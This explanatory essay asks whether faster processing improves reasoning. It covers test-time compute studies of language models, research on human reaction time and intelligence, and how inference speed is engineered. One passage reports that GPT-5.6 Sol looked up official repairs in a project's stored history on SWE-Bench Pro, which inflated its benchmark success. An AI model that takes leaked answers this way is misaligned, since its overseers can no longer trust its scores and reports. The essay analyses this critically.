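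*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at each of their effort settings. On Terminal-Bench, where a model carries out tasks at a computer's command line, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at "high" and 73 at "xhigh". At "xhigh" it solved five tasks that it had failed at "high", but failed eight that it had solved. This is weak evidence that the extra effort did harm, because each task ran only once per setting and repeated runs on another benchmark produced such reversals about as often as chance would. There is clearer evidence of waste on tasks that a model solved at every setting, where the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

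Extra computation doesn't always make up for a weaker model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, gave 60 competition problems to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solved 77% of them at about 5 cents each. When it wrote three answers and chose one, it solved 87% at about 18 cents each. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 95% in a single attempt at about 10 cents each. On programming problems, Flash did better than Opus in a single attempt, solving 99% compared with 93%.

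### When longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. In one task, the model must say how many fruits there are when the prompt mentions an apple and an orange along with some irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. With five distracting statements in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The models' chains of thought sometimes included the simple answer before returning to the distractions.

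The evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy is stronger for Claude than for R1. Claude's accuracy fell even when the researchers set the reasoning budget. R1's accuracy fell steeply only when they left the length of its reasoning uncontrolled, sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length. The model may have reasoned longer on those answers because it was already confused. The same doubt applies to *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which also sorted answers by length. It found that longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark it tested when the prompt contained misleading material.

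Longer reasoning could itself reduce accuracy, because each added step is another chance to make an error. If each step has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error that the model never detects, a chain of 1,000 steps is free of errors 37% of the time and a chain of 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues, who use accumulating errors to explain why accuracy often rises with length and then falls. They also find that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable.

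Many of the falling curves, however, have another explanation. Easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, so the chains still running at a large budget are mostly for hard problems. Suppose four chains are running and three have correct answers. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining chains drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separated the two effects by interrupting models at regular points and asking for an answer. In a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy among the chains still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that continued gained 8.5 points, but the change in which chains were running lowered accuracy by 16.8. In all six models tested, the chains that kept going improved on average.

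Zhou and colleagues also took 379 places where the 1.5-billion-parameter model already had a right answer, and restarted it four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the 379 places the model never lost the right answer, and a few problems caused most of the losses. Stopping every chain at the best moment, which would require knowing the right answers, would raise accuracy by only about two percentage points but save 39% of the tokens, so saving tokens is the better reason to stop early.

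*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports a larger difference. For six models, the best accuracy during reasoning was an estimated 5.6 to 13.4 points higher than the accuracy at the end. Part of that difference may not be real, because accuracy at each point was estimated from a limited number of sampled answers, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

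As computation increases, the newest models' scores on ordinary benchmarks seem to level off more often than they clearly fall. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can organise scattered information, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at a higher setting and its score fell by 1.0 point, well within the margin of error. Such results don't show that newer models can no longer be distracted, because ordinary benchmarks contain few of the traps that Gema and colleagues set on purpose.

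### Recognising a right answer

Thinking for longer, or trying again, produces more candidate answers, but somebody or something still has to choose among them. Yang and colleagues write the chance of success as a product:

P(correct) = P(at least one candidate is right) × P(a right one is chosen, if there is one).

More computation raises the chance that at least one attempt produces a right answer. If a checker recognises every right answer, one will be selected whenever it appears, so further attempts can only help. Without such a checker, extra attempts can produce wrong answers that are chosen over a right one.

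Yang and colleagues used five models and 100 programming problems, for a total of 500 cases. In each case, they compared ways of choosing one of three candidate programs.

| Method | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 |
| Three candidates, the model picks one | 376 |
| The same, but keeping the first candidate if the model makes no usable choice | 437 |
| The same candidates, chosen by the examples published with the problem | 453 |

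Letting the model choose did worse than a single attempt, mainly because it often failed to return a usable choice. Even with that fault fixed, running the programs on the published examples did better than the model's judgement and used no extra tokens. On mathematics problems, which have no such examples, the models' judgement did about as well as a majority vote, with 186 correct answers out of 292 against 182.

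On *InfoOrgBench*, combining three runs by majority vote took three times the computation and raised the score by 0.5 points. Using the answer key to pick the best of the three would have raised it by 4.5 points. Most of the possible gain therefore lay in choosing better among the existing candidates, and a faster machine that only produced more candidates would not capture it.

More computation seems to keep improving answers for longer when software can verify them completely. The models in *WybeCoder* (2026) write programs along with formal proofs of the programs' correctness, and their results show no sign of levelling off over several orders of magnitude of computation. A checker also saves effort on easy tasks. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest setting and raised it only after a failed check. This matched or beat the highest setting for every model and benchmark, at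 a lower cost for most of the commercial models. Part of the advantage comes from the extra attempts, since a task counts as solved if any setting solves it.

### When the evidence runs out

Someone tosses a coin ten times and gets seven heads. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a best estimate of

(7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.67

for the probability of heads, with a standard deviation of 0.13. There is a 95% chance that the true value lies between 0.39 and 0.89. The calculation takes a handful of steps, and a machine a billion times faster gets the same numbers. If the question is which side the coin favours, the best answer is heads, and it has an 89% chance of being right. No amount of reasoning about the same ten tosses can raise that figure.

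Simulating a million tosses of a coin with an assumed bias of 0.67 would give no information about the real coin. Halving the uncertainty about the real coin's bias takes about 40 more real tosses. At five seconds a toss, that is over three minutes, however fast the processor is. Factoring a 400-digit number is different because the number already determines its factors, so computation alone can find them.

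Real problems often mix the two. In another task that Gema and colleagues built, a model predicts a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer without seeing any examples, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. When the prompt included eight or 16 other students with their grades, its predictions kept tracking study time closely however long it reasoned. The examples gave the model evidence about which facts mattered, which it couldn't work out without them.

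Scores on *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 problems that combine several kinds of thinking, show a similar pattern. Raising effort from "medium" to "high" adds an average of 0.26 on the benchmark's ability scale for logical reasoning and 0.22 for quantitative reasoning, but only about 0.12 for world knowledge. A model that never learned a fact can sometimes infer it from others, but often it can't. However, spatial problems gain just as little at this step, and missing information is a less obvious explanation for them.

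An agent that can act may use extra computation to collect evidence, which makes the gains from that computation harder to interpret. In Sun and colleagues' tests on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, the project's stored history sometimes contained the official repair. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the repair on 16% of tasks at "low" effort and on 75% at "xhigh". When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at "xhigh" fell from 77% to 59%, which suggests that some of the apparent gain from longer thinking came from finding the answer.

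Losing evidence can harm an answer as much as never having it. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to learn the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model with two kinds of memory. In the standard version, the model keeps only the notes it selects. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. The costs are for the whole test.

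| Effort | Notes only | Cost | Reasoning kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With notes only, going from no effort to the maximum adds 27.5 points. Better memory adds 61.5 points even with no effort. Higher effort also mostly lowers the total cost, presumably because better planning wastes fewer moves. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar gain for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher with fewer output tokens once it could keep what it had learned. Stored reasoning preserves steps as well as evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing information. But a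 faster processor would have helped the version with less memory much less than access to what it had already seen.

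## Processing speed and intelligence in people

People who do well on intelligence tests also tend to respond faster in very simple tasks, and psychologists have argued for over a century about why. If fast processing makes people intelligent, a higher computation rate might directly improve human inference. But reaction time depends on more than processing speed, and people who react quickly may differ from others in many other ways.

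### Reaction times and test scores

In a reaction-time task, a person presses a key as soon as a signal appears. The simple version has one signal and one key, while in the choice version the person picks the key that matches the signal. Inspection time is a related measure that doesn't require a fast response. A screen briefly shows two lines and then covers them, and the researcher finds the shortest display time at which the person can still reliably say which line was longer.

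People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as puzzles with shapes. The general factor, g, is a statistical summary of what scores on different tests have in common. Fluid intelligence, a narrower concept, is the ability to solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge. Researchers often measure it with matrix tests such as Raven's, in which people work out the rules behind a grid of figures and choose the missing one.

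People with faster reactions tend to have higher general intelligence (g), according to a meta-analysis of 172 studies and 53,542 people cited in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023). That paper calls the correlations strong, but *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* (Schmitz, Rotter and Wilhelm, 2018) calls the relation moderate, which fits the figures from individual samples better. Among the 1,176 participants in the 2023 paper, g correlated at 0.25 with one test of processing speed and at 0.43 with another. If both measures follow a bell curve, the faster of two randomly chosen people has the higher g about 58% of the time at a correlation of 0.25 and 64% at 0.43. The strength of the relationship also varies with age, according to *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with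 age* (Der and Deary, 2017), a study of 2,196 people around the ages of 30, 50 and 69.

According to *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023), the psychologist Arthur Jensen speculated that processing speed reflects basic differences between nervous systems, which could be a major source of g. *A watershed model of individual differences in fluid intelligence* (Kievit, Davis and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways speed could affect intelligence, both due to Timothy Salthouse. A slow thinker may run out of time before completing the necessary operations, or may be unable to keep several pieces of information in mind at once because early results fade before later steps can use them. Unlike the first mechanism, the second could lower scores even on a test with no time limit.

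### Waiting for enough evidence

How long people take to respond also depends on how sure they want to be. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, both equally likely, and you have to decide which. In the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, you keep tossing until heads or tails is ahead by a fixed number. Each toss added to the lead multiplies the odds that you are right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If you stop at a lead of 7, the odds are 17 to 1, and you will be wrong 5.5% of the time after an average of 31 tosses. If you wait for a lead of 11, you will be wrong only 1.1% of the time but need an average of 54 tosses.

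For a test with the same error rate e in both directions, the average number of observations is approximately

(1 − 2e) × ln((1 − e) / e) / I,

where I is the average evidence from one observation, measured as the logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds. The part before the division is 2.65 for an error rate of 5% and 4.50 for 1%. Cutting errors from 5% to 1% therefore takes about 1.7 times as many observations, whatever the coin.

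Someone who tosses twice as fast can stop at the same lead of 7 and answer in half the time, with the same error rate. They can instead wait for a lead of 12, which reduces errors to 0.8% and still takes slightly less time than the slower person needs to reach 7.

The diffusion model applies the same idea to quick decisions between two options. Evidence x starts halfway between two boundaries, one for each answer, and changes according to

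dx = v dt + noise.

The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence moves toward the correct answer. The distance between the boundaries, a, measures caution. The non-decision time T covers everything else, such as seeing the signal and pressing the key. Noise sometimes carries the evidence to the wrong boundary. If the noise has unit strength, the error rate and the average response time are

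e = 1 / (1 + exp(av)) and T + (a / 2v) × (1 − 2e).

The first row of the table uses average values from a large study of ageing, and each of the others changes one of them.

| | v | a | T | Response time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 1.58 | 1.91 | 0.38 s | 0.93 s | 4.7% |
| Higher drift rate | 1.90 | 1.91 | 0.38 s | 0.86 s | 2.6% |
| Less caution | 1.58 | 1.72 | 0.38 s | 0.86 s | 6.2% |
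| Shorter non-decision time | 1.58 | 1.91 | 0.31 s | 0.86 s | 4.7% |

The last three people have the same average reaction time for different reasons. Researchers can distinguish these reasons by fitting the model to each person's errors and the whole spread of their response times.

### Why people slow down with age

The averages come from *Mental speed is high until age 60* (von Krause, Radev and Voss, 2022), which applied the model to data from 1,185,882 people aged 10 to 80. The participants had taken an online test of racial attitudes, in which they sorted words and pictures with two keys. Average response times rose from about age 20, by about 0.006 seconds a year until the early sixties. But the drift rate kept rising until about 30, stayed roughly level until 60 and then declined.

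Caution and non-decision time explain the earlier slowing. Caution rose by about 0.011 a year from the age of 18, and non-decision time by about 0.002 seconds a year from 15. According to the formula, between the ages of 20 and 60 the rise in caution adds 0.16 seconds and the rise in non-decision time adds 0.08, which together account for the entire slowdown of about 0.24 seconds.

The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they aged, and it used only one kind of task. Other tasks give different results for drift rate. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, a meta-analysis, notes that earlier studies had found lower, equal and even higher drift rates in older adults. In *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence*, the correlation between age and drift rate ranged from −0.34 to 0.25 depending on the task,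 while caution and non-decision time increased with age on every task. The finding that older people are more cautious and have longer non-decision times is therefore more secure than the finding that drift rate stays level in middle age.

### More evidence or better evidence

The drift rate is the model parameter most consistently linked with intelligence. In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, a factor based on drift rates from five tasks correlated with all the other ability factors. Many psychologists call the drift rate "processing speed", but it can be high for two reasons. In the coin example, evidence builds up faster if you toss more often or if each toss is more informative. With a coin that lands heads 70% or 30% of the time, waiting for a lead of 4 takes only about 9 tosses and gives an error rate of 3.3%. Someone with this coin would decide sooner and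 more accurately without tossing faster.

In *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026) tried to separate speed from efficiency. They used a model in which evidence for each possible answer builds up at its own rate, and the first answer with enough evidence is chosen. The average of these rates measures how fast a person gathers evidence overall. The difference between the rates for the right and wrong answers measures how well the person picks out relevant evidence. If those rates rise from 3 and 1 to 4 and 2, the person gathers evidence faster but is no better at selecting it.

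The participants included over 1,000 young adults and over 9,000 children who looked at a series of pictures. In the harder condition, they said whether each picture matched the one two before it. Across all the tasks, the drift rate correlated at 0.59 to 0.89 with the difference between the rates, but only at 0.14 to 0.35 with their average. In the harder condition, the difference explained about 20% of the variation in overall cognitive scores in both groups, and the average explained less than 1%.

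That condition is itself a test of working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information briefly, which probably inflates the 20%. In an easier condition, where participants compared each picture with a single target, the difference explained 5% of the variation in the adults and 15% in the children. Weigard and colleagues acknowledge that both models could be wrong about how people decide. Still, the average rate, the closest of these measures to raw speed, explained almost none of the variation in either condition.

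### What a time limit does to the correlation

Many intelligence tests have time limits, so a fast worker may score higher simply by reaching more questions. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (Borter, Schlegel and Troche, 2023) describes two earlier experiments with conflicting results on how much this contributes to the correlation between mental speed and test scores. In one, half the participants took timed intelligence tests and half took untimed ones. The correlation was slightly higher for the untimed tests, though the difference wasn't significant. In the other, 367 people took both kinds of test, and speed correlated more strongly with scores on the timed one. The two experiments also measured speed differently, the first with reaction times on a computer and the second with clerical tasks on paper.

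Borter and colleagues gave 200 people a reasoning test whose sections had time limits of three or four minutes. They measured mental speed with a Hick task, in which participants see one, two or four boxes and press the key that matches the box where a signal appears. Reasoning and reaction time correlated at −0.42. The researchers then estimated the effect of the time limits from the questions people didn't reach. When they removed this effect statistically, the correlation weakened only slightly.

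They also split reaction time into a basic part, which was the same however many boxes there were, and a part that grew with the number of boxes. After they removed the effect of the time limit, only the second part correlated with reasoning. The basic part correlated with the effect of the time limit. So the limit seems to create the link between basic reaction time and reasoning scores, but not the link between those scores and the extra time people need when there are more boxes. However, this was a statistical adjustment, and nobody in the experiment took the test without a limit.

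Gonthier compared performance on Raven's matrices under three timing conditions. Even a time limit long enough for everyone to finish at a leisurely pace made people hurry from the first question and reduced their accuracy by 0.35 standard deviations, or about five IQ points. The reduction remained after he accounted for the time people spent on each question, so lost time can't be the whole explanation. People under time pressure were also less confident and used poorer strategies.

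### Hard questions take good solvers longer

Schirner and colleagues studied a matrix test of 24 increasingly difficult questions with no time limit. Participants with a higher g were faster on the tests of processing speed, but on this test they took longer over their correct answers, with a correlation of 0.50 between g and response time. This could be partly because the test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so only good solvers reach the hardest questions. The researchers therefore examined each question separately and found that higher scorers were faster on the first eight and slower on the remaining sixteen.

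This fits other studies, reviewed by Gonthier, which found that able people spend much longer on difficult problems. Guessing may exaggerate the pattern. The comparison used only correct answers, and some low scorers who got a hard question right probably guessed, which is quick.

To explain the pattern, Schirner and colleagues built computer models of the brains of 650 participants. Each model had 379 regions, linked according to scans of that person's nerve fibres. They adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition between regions until activity in the simulated regions rose and fell together as it did in the person's brain scans. They then connected each model to a simulated circuit that chooses between two options. When the circuit's inputs were more synchronised and weaker, it took longer to decide but made fewer mistakes.

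The test scores, response times and scans are measurements, but the decisions and their explanation in terms of excitation and inhibition come from simulation. For one pair of brain regions, the models' accuracy correlated at 0.77 with participants' test scores, but only when people were averaged into groups, which cancels out most of the differences between individuals. Among individuals, overall synchrony in the scans correlated at 0.13 with response time on the test and at 0.02 with g. Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that many other mechanisms could produce the same data, though the finding about hard questions doesn't depend on the simulation.

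### Raising speed with nicotine

A correlation can't show whether speed causes intelligence, so *Faster, but not smarter* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2018) tested whether increasing people's speed with nicotine, given through the skin, would make them more intelligent. The conference abstract, *Faster equals smarter?*, reports 47 participants. Each was tested with nicotine and with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. In one task, participants memorised a short list and then judged whether an item had been on it.

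Nicotine shortened reaction times in this task (p = 0.026) and the delay before the P3, a brain wave associated with evaluating a stimulus (p = 0.010). It had no significant effect on intelligence test scores (p = 0.078). Schubert and colleagues conclude that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence.

The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. If people's results correlate at 0.8 when they repeat a task, the reaction-time result implies that nicotine made them faster by about 0.2 standard deviations. If the correlation between speed and intelligence is 0.4 and entirely causal, their scores should then rise by 0.08 standard deviations, or about 1.2 IQ points. But the standard error of the average change would be about 1.4 points, so the experiment would usually miss an effect of that size, though it is better evidence against a large one.

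An earlier experiment, *Smoking and Raven IQ*, found that participants scored higher on Raven's matrices when they smoked than when they didn't. But people know whether they are smoking, so their expectations could have affected the result. Nicotine may also improve attention, so even a clear rise in scores wouldn't show that speed was responsible.

### Speed, working memory or a healthier brain

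Kievit and colleagues argue that processing speed influences intelligence. Their data from 555 adults aged 18 to 87 fitted a model in which the organisation of white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, affects processing speed, which in turn affects fluid intelligence. They also cite a study that tested 185 children twice, in which the data best fitted a model where improvements in speed led to better working memory, which led to better reasoning. But Schirner and colleagues point out that training people to process information faster doesn't improve their performance on tasks they haven't practised. Kievit and colleagues also needed several partly independent measures of speed in their model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole brain runs at a single speed.

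Others think working memory is the main basis of reasoning. This would explain why complex reaction-time tasks, which require people to keep more in mind, predict intelligence better than simple ones. It may also explain the "worst performance rule", the finding that a person's slowest responses often predict intelligence better than their fastest. If brains differed only in overall speed, a slower brain would take longer on its fast and slow responses by the same factor, and both should predict intelligence about equally well. Schmitz and colleagues report that the rule doesn't hold in every study, and that some researchers attribute it to lapses of attention.

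Schubert and colleagues prefer a third explanation, in which structural properties of the brain affect both speed and intelligence. Schirner and colleagues cite studies in which reaction time also predicts death, even after adjusting for smoking, education and social class, probably because reaction time is in part a sign of general health. A shared cause of this kind could produce the correlation with intelligence even if speed contributed nothing. But "structural properties" is vague, and better wiring could improve reasoning partly by making signals faster or more reliable. The evidence counts most clearly against raw speed as the main cause, and does much less to distinguish between the other two explanations.

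### Speeding up one person

Even a perfectly measured correlation between processing speed and intelligence wouldn't show what happens when the same brain runs faster. Good typists are usually both faster and more accurate than beginners, but any typist who tries to go faster makes more mistakes. Kievit and colleagues warn that differences between people may not match changes within one person.

Suppose we doubled the speed of everything in an average person's brain, including the rate at which memories fade. In the diffusion model, their response time would fall from 0.93 to 0.46 seconds, and their error rate would stay at 4.7%. Because the model measures evidence relative to noise, fitting it to the new data would give a drift rate 1.4 times higher and caution 1.4 times lower, even though the person was following the same procedure.

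A person whose mental processes all ran twice as fast would give the same answers on an untimed test in half the time. Differences in people's accuracy on these tests therefore can't come from running the same program at different speeds. Salthouse's second mechanism requires thinking to speed up while forgetting does not, which changes how much information is still available at each step. A computer program normally keeps its intermediate results until it needs them, however slowly it runs.

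On a timed test, doubling someone's speed has the same effect as doubling the time allowed, provided they know about the change and can plan for it. Experiments that vary the time limit for the same people would therefore show the effect of speed better than correlations between people, although Gonthier's results suggest that some of the benefit of extra time comes from feeling less hurried.

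## What sets the speed of a running AI model

Several companies now sell the same language model at two or more speeds, so it is almost routine to test whether a model's answers change when it runs faster, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Whether comparing the speeds is a fair test of the invariance argument depends on what the companies change to make the model faster.

### How a language model writes a token

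A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that the developer sets by training. When a request arrives, the machine passes all the prompt's tokens through the layers together and stores some results for each of them. It then writes the answer in a loop:

1. The machine turns the latest token into a list of several thousand numbers.
2. Each layer multiplies the list by tables of weights and combines it with the stored results for earlier tokens.
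3. After the last layer, the machine has a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.
4. It draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Nearly all the work is in the second step. For one user, the machine needs each weight for only one multiplication and one addition, but it has to fetch the weight from memory first. Fetching usually takes much longer than the arithmetic, which gives a simple bound:

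time per token ≥ bytes of active weights / memory bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read per second. The active weights are the ones the model uses for the current token. Many large models are divided into sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each token, so the active weights can be a small fraction of the total.

Suppose a model has 50 GB of active weights, spread over eight chips that each read 3.35 TB a second. Together the chips read 26.8 TB a second, so a token takes at least 1.9 milliseconds, and the model can write at most about 540 tokens a second. If each weight takes up one byte, each token requires 10¹¹ operations. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, the eight would finish the arithmetic in 0.0125 milliseconds and spend over 99% of their time waiting for data, so doubling their arithmetic speed would not make the model write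 faster.

Two other steps reduce the maximum rate. In a long conversation, the machine also has to read the stored results for earlier tokens. If these take up 10 GB, the time per token rises to 2.2 milliseconds. The chips must also exchange results. If the model has 60 layers, each with two exchanges of 10 microseconds, the exchanges add 1.2 milliseconds per token, and the rate drops to about 290 tokens a second.

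Adding chips may not help. With 16 chips the reading time halves, but if each exchange then takes twice as long, the rate falls slightly, to about 284. Cerebras (2026) describes such a crossover point, beyond which more hardware makes a model slower. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells unusually large chips as an alternative to these, but the arithmetic supports it.

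### Sharing each reading among users

In batching, a machine fetches a weight once and uses it for many users' tokens before it fetches the next. The table shows the eight chips serving different numbers of users, each of whom has 1 GB of stored results. Its figures exclude exchanges between chips and are based on the assumption that every user's token needs the same weights.

| Users | Time per token | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total |
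|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 ms | 525 | 525 |
| 16 | 2.5 ms | 406 | 6,500 |
| 64 | 4.3 ms | 235 | 15,000 |
| 256 | 11.4 ms | 88 | 22,400 |

Larger batches raise throughput but make each user wait longer. A company that cuts the batch from 256 users to 64 makes every conversation 2.7 times faster, but the machine's total output falls by a third, so each token costs about 1.5 times as much. In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens need different weights, so large batches raise throughput less than the table suggests.

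How much better one machine is than another also depends on the speed each user wants. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, found that Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system had 20 times the throughput of the older H100 at 40 tokens a second per user, and 100 times at 120 tokens a second.

Batching does not change the output probabilities if the arithmetic is exact, because each user's calculation is separate. But computers round their results, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100, but adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A different batch size or chip can change this order. The effect on the probabilities is normally tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks. The rest of the answer may then differ between runs, though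 neither version is better on average.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

A transformer can process tokens in parallel if it already has them, so it reads a prompt faster than it writes an answer. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a small, fast draft model guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, reading its weights only once.

The check can preserve the large model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the large model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, while the draft model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The machine accepts a guess with probability

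min(1, large model's probability / draft model's probability).

It therefore accepts A two-thirds of the time and B always. This produces A with probability 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. In the remaining 0.3 of cases, the machine rejects A and draws from the tokens that the draft model underrated. Here that is only B, so B's total is 0.4, as it should be. A looser rule that accepts any plausible guess would be faster but would change the distribution.

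If the large model accepts each guess with probability 0.8, four guesses produce an average of

(1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) = 3.4

tokens per pass, including one that comes from the large model itself. The total work goes up, because the machine throws away some of its guesses, but it uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. The method also shortens the chain of passes that must happen in order. It helps most where the text is predictable, and much less where each token is hard to guess.

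Other models produce many tokens at once with no larger model to check them. Suppose such a model has to fill two blanks with the name of an American city, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. If it picks both words at once and independently, half its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". It can correct such errors by revising the text over several rounds, but each round takes time. These models don't reproduce the distribution of a model that writes one token at a time, so their speed is not evidence for or against invariance.

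### Reading fewer bytes, or reading them faster

Developers can also store each weight in fewer bits. If they cut 90% of the 50 GB in the example from eight bits per weight to four, the machine has about 27.5 GB to read, and the ceiling rises from 540 tokens a second to about 975. Rounding the weights changes the model's probabilities, though often only slightly.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) combines this method with speculative decoding. Xiaomi reports more than 1,000 tokens a second from a model with a trillion parameters (weights), on a single machine with eight ordinary graphics chips. The draft model fills in a block of tokens in one pass. Xiaomi found that storing every weight in four bits harmed complex reasoning and coding, so it did this only for the experts and trained the model to tolerate the rounding. According to Xiaomi, the speculative decoding is lossless, but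 the rounded model is only "essentially on par" with the original, so the fast version is a slightly different program.

Cerebras keeps the weights unchanged but stores them closer to the cores that use them. Its WSE-3 chip is an entire silicon wafer with 900,000 cores and 44 GB of memory beside them. The memory can deliver 21 petabytes a second, over 6,000 times as much as one chip in the earlier example. A large model needs several wafers, each holding some of the layers, and the results for each token pass from one wafer to the next. The output distribution stays the same apart from rounding.

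At that bandwidth, reading weights should no longer be the main delay. A wafer could read its whole memory in about two microseconds, so even a model spread over 100 wafers would need only 0.2 milliseconds per token to read its weights. At 750 tokens a second, the speed Cerebras reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each token takes 1.33 milliseconds. Most of that time probably goes to operations that must run in sequence and to moving results between and within wafers.

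The company's next system, the CS-4, fits this reading. A press release carried by AI Infra Summit (2026) calls memory bandwidth "the determining factor" in speed and puts the new figure at 43.2 petabytes a second per wafer. SemiAnalysis expects the doubled bandwidth to nearly double each user's speed, but explains that Cerebras doubled it by doubling the chip's clock speed. That also speeds up the arithmetic, so a twofold gain wouldn't show that bandwidth was responsible. Each wafer still has 44 GB of memory, so larger models will still need many wafers. In one test, the CS-4 reportedly processed more than 4,400 tokens a second with GPT-OSS-120B, a much smaller model than the leading ones (Techzine, *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference*).

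### Buying the same model at a higher speed

Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". Anthropic doesn't explain how the faster configuration works, but smaller batches alone could produce a gain of that size. When the mode launched for Claude Opus 4.6, it cost up to six times the standard rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Opus 4.8, the price fell to $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the standard prices given in Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026). Anthropic has since added newer models to the mode, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

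Fast mode speeds up the writing of the answer but does not shorten the wait for its first token. Suppose the first token takes two seconds and the model then writes 50 tokens a second. Fast mode cuts the total time for a 1,000-token answer from 22 seconds to 10, but for a 50-token answer only from 3 seconds to 2.4.

Anthropic distinguishes fast mode, which shortens the time per step, from a lower effort setting, which reduces the number of steps. Of the two, only fast mode should leave the quality of answers unchanged.

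OpenAI sells two faster tiers. *Fast mode* runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price. Ultrafast, introduced in August in OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), uses Cerebras hardware to run the model at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed. It began as a preview for selected customers. OpenAI has since extended Ultrafast to GPT-6.1 Sol and its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, according to *Using GPT-6*.

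Xiaomi charged three times its normal price for about ten times the speed, during a two-week trial in June.

### Whether the answers stay the same

Ultrafast is the closest of these services to a test of the invariance argument. Cerebras says it uses the same architecture, weights, precision and reasoning settings as the standard service, and that only the hardware differs. If that is right, its quality should in theory be the same, and a measured difference would point to a fault or an undisclosed change.

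The published evidence is consistent with the prediction but is a weak test of it. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports that the fast version completed tasks from GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional work, 5.6 times faster "with no quality degradation". Cerebras ran this comparison itself and later described the tasks as a "quality-matched sample". If Cerebras picked tasks on which both versions did equally well, the sample can show how much time the fast version saves, but not whether its quality is the same on other tasks.

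Cerebras also timed the fast version on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions. It finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. But Claude is a different model, so this comparison doesn't show whether faster hardware changes a model's answers.

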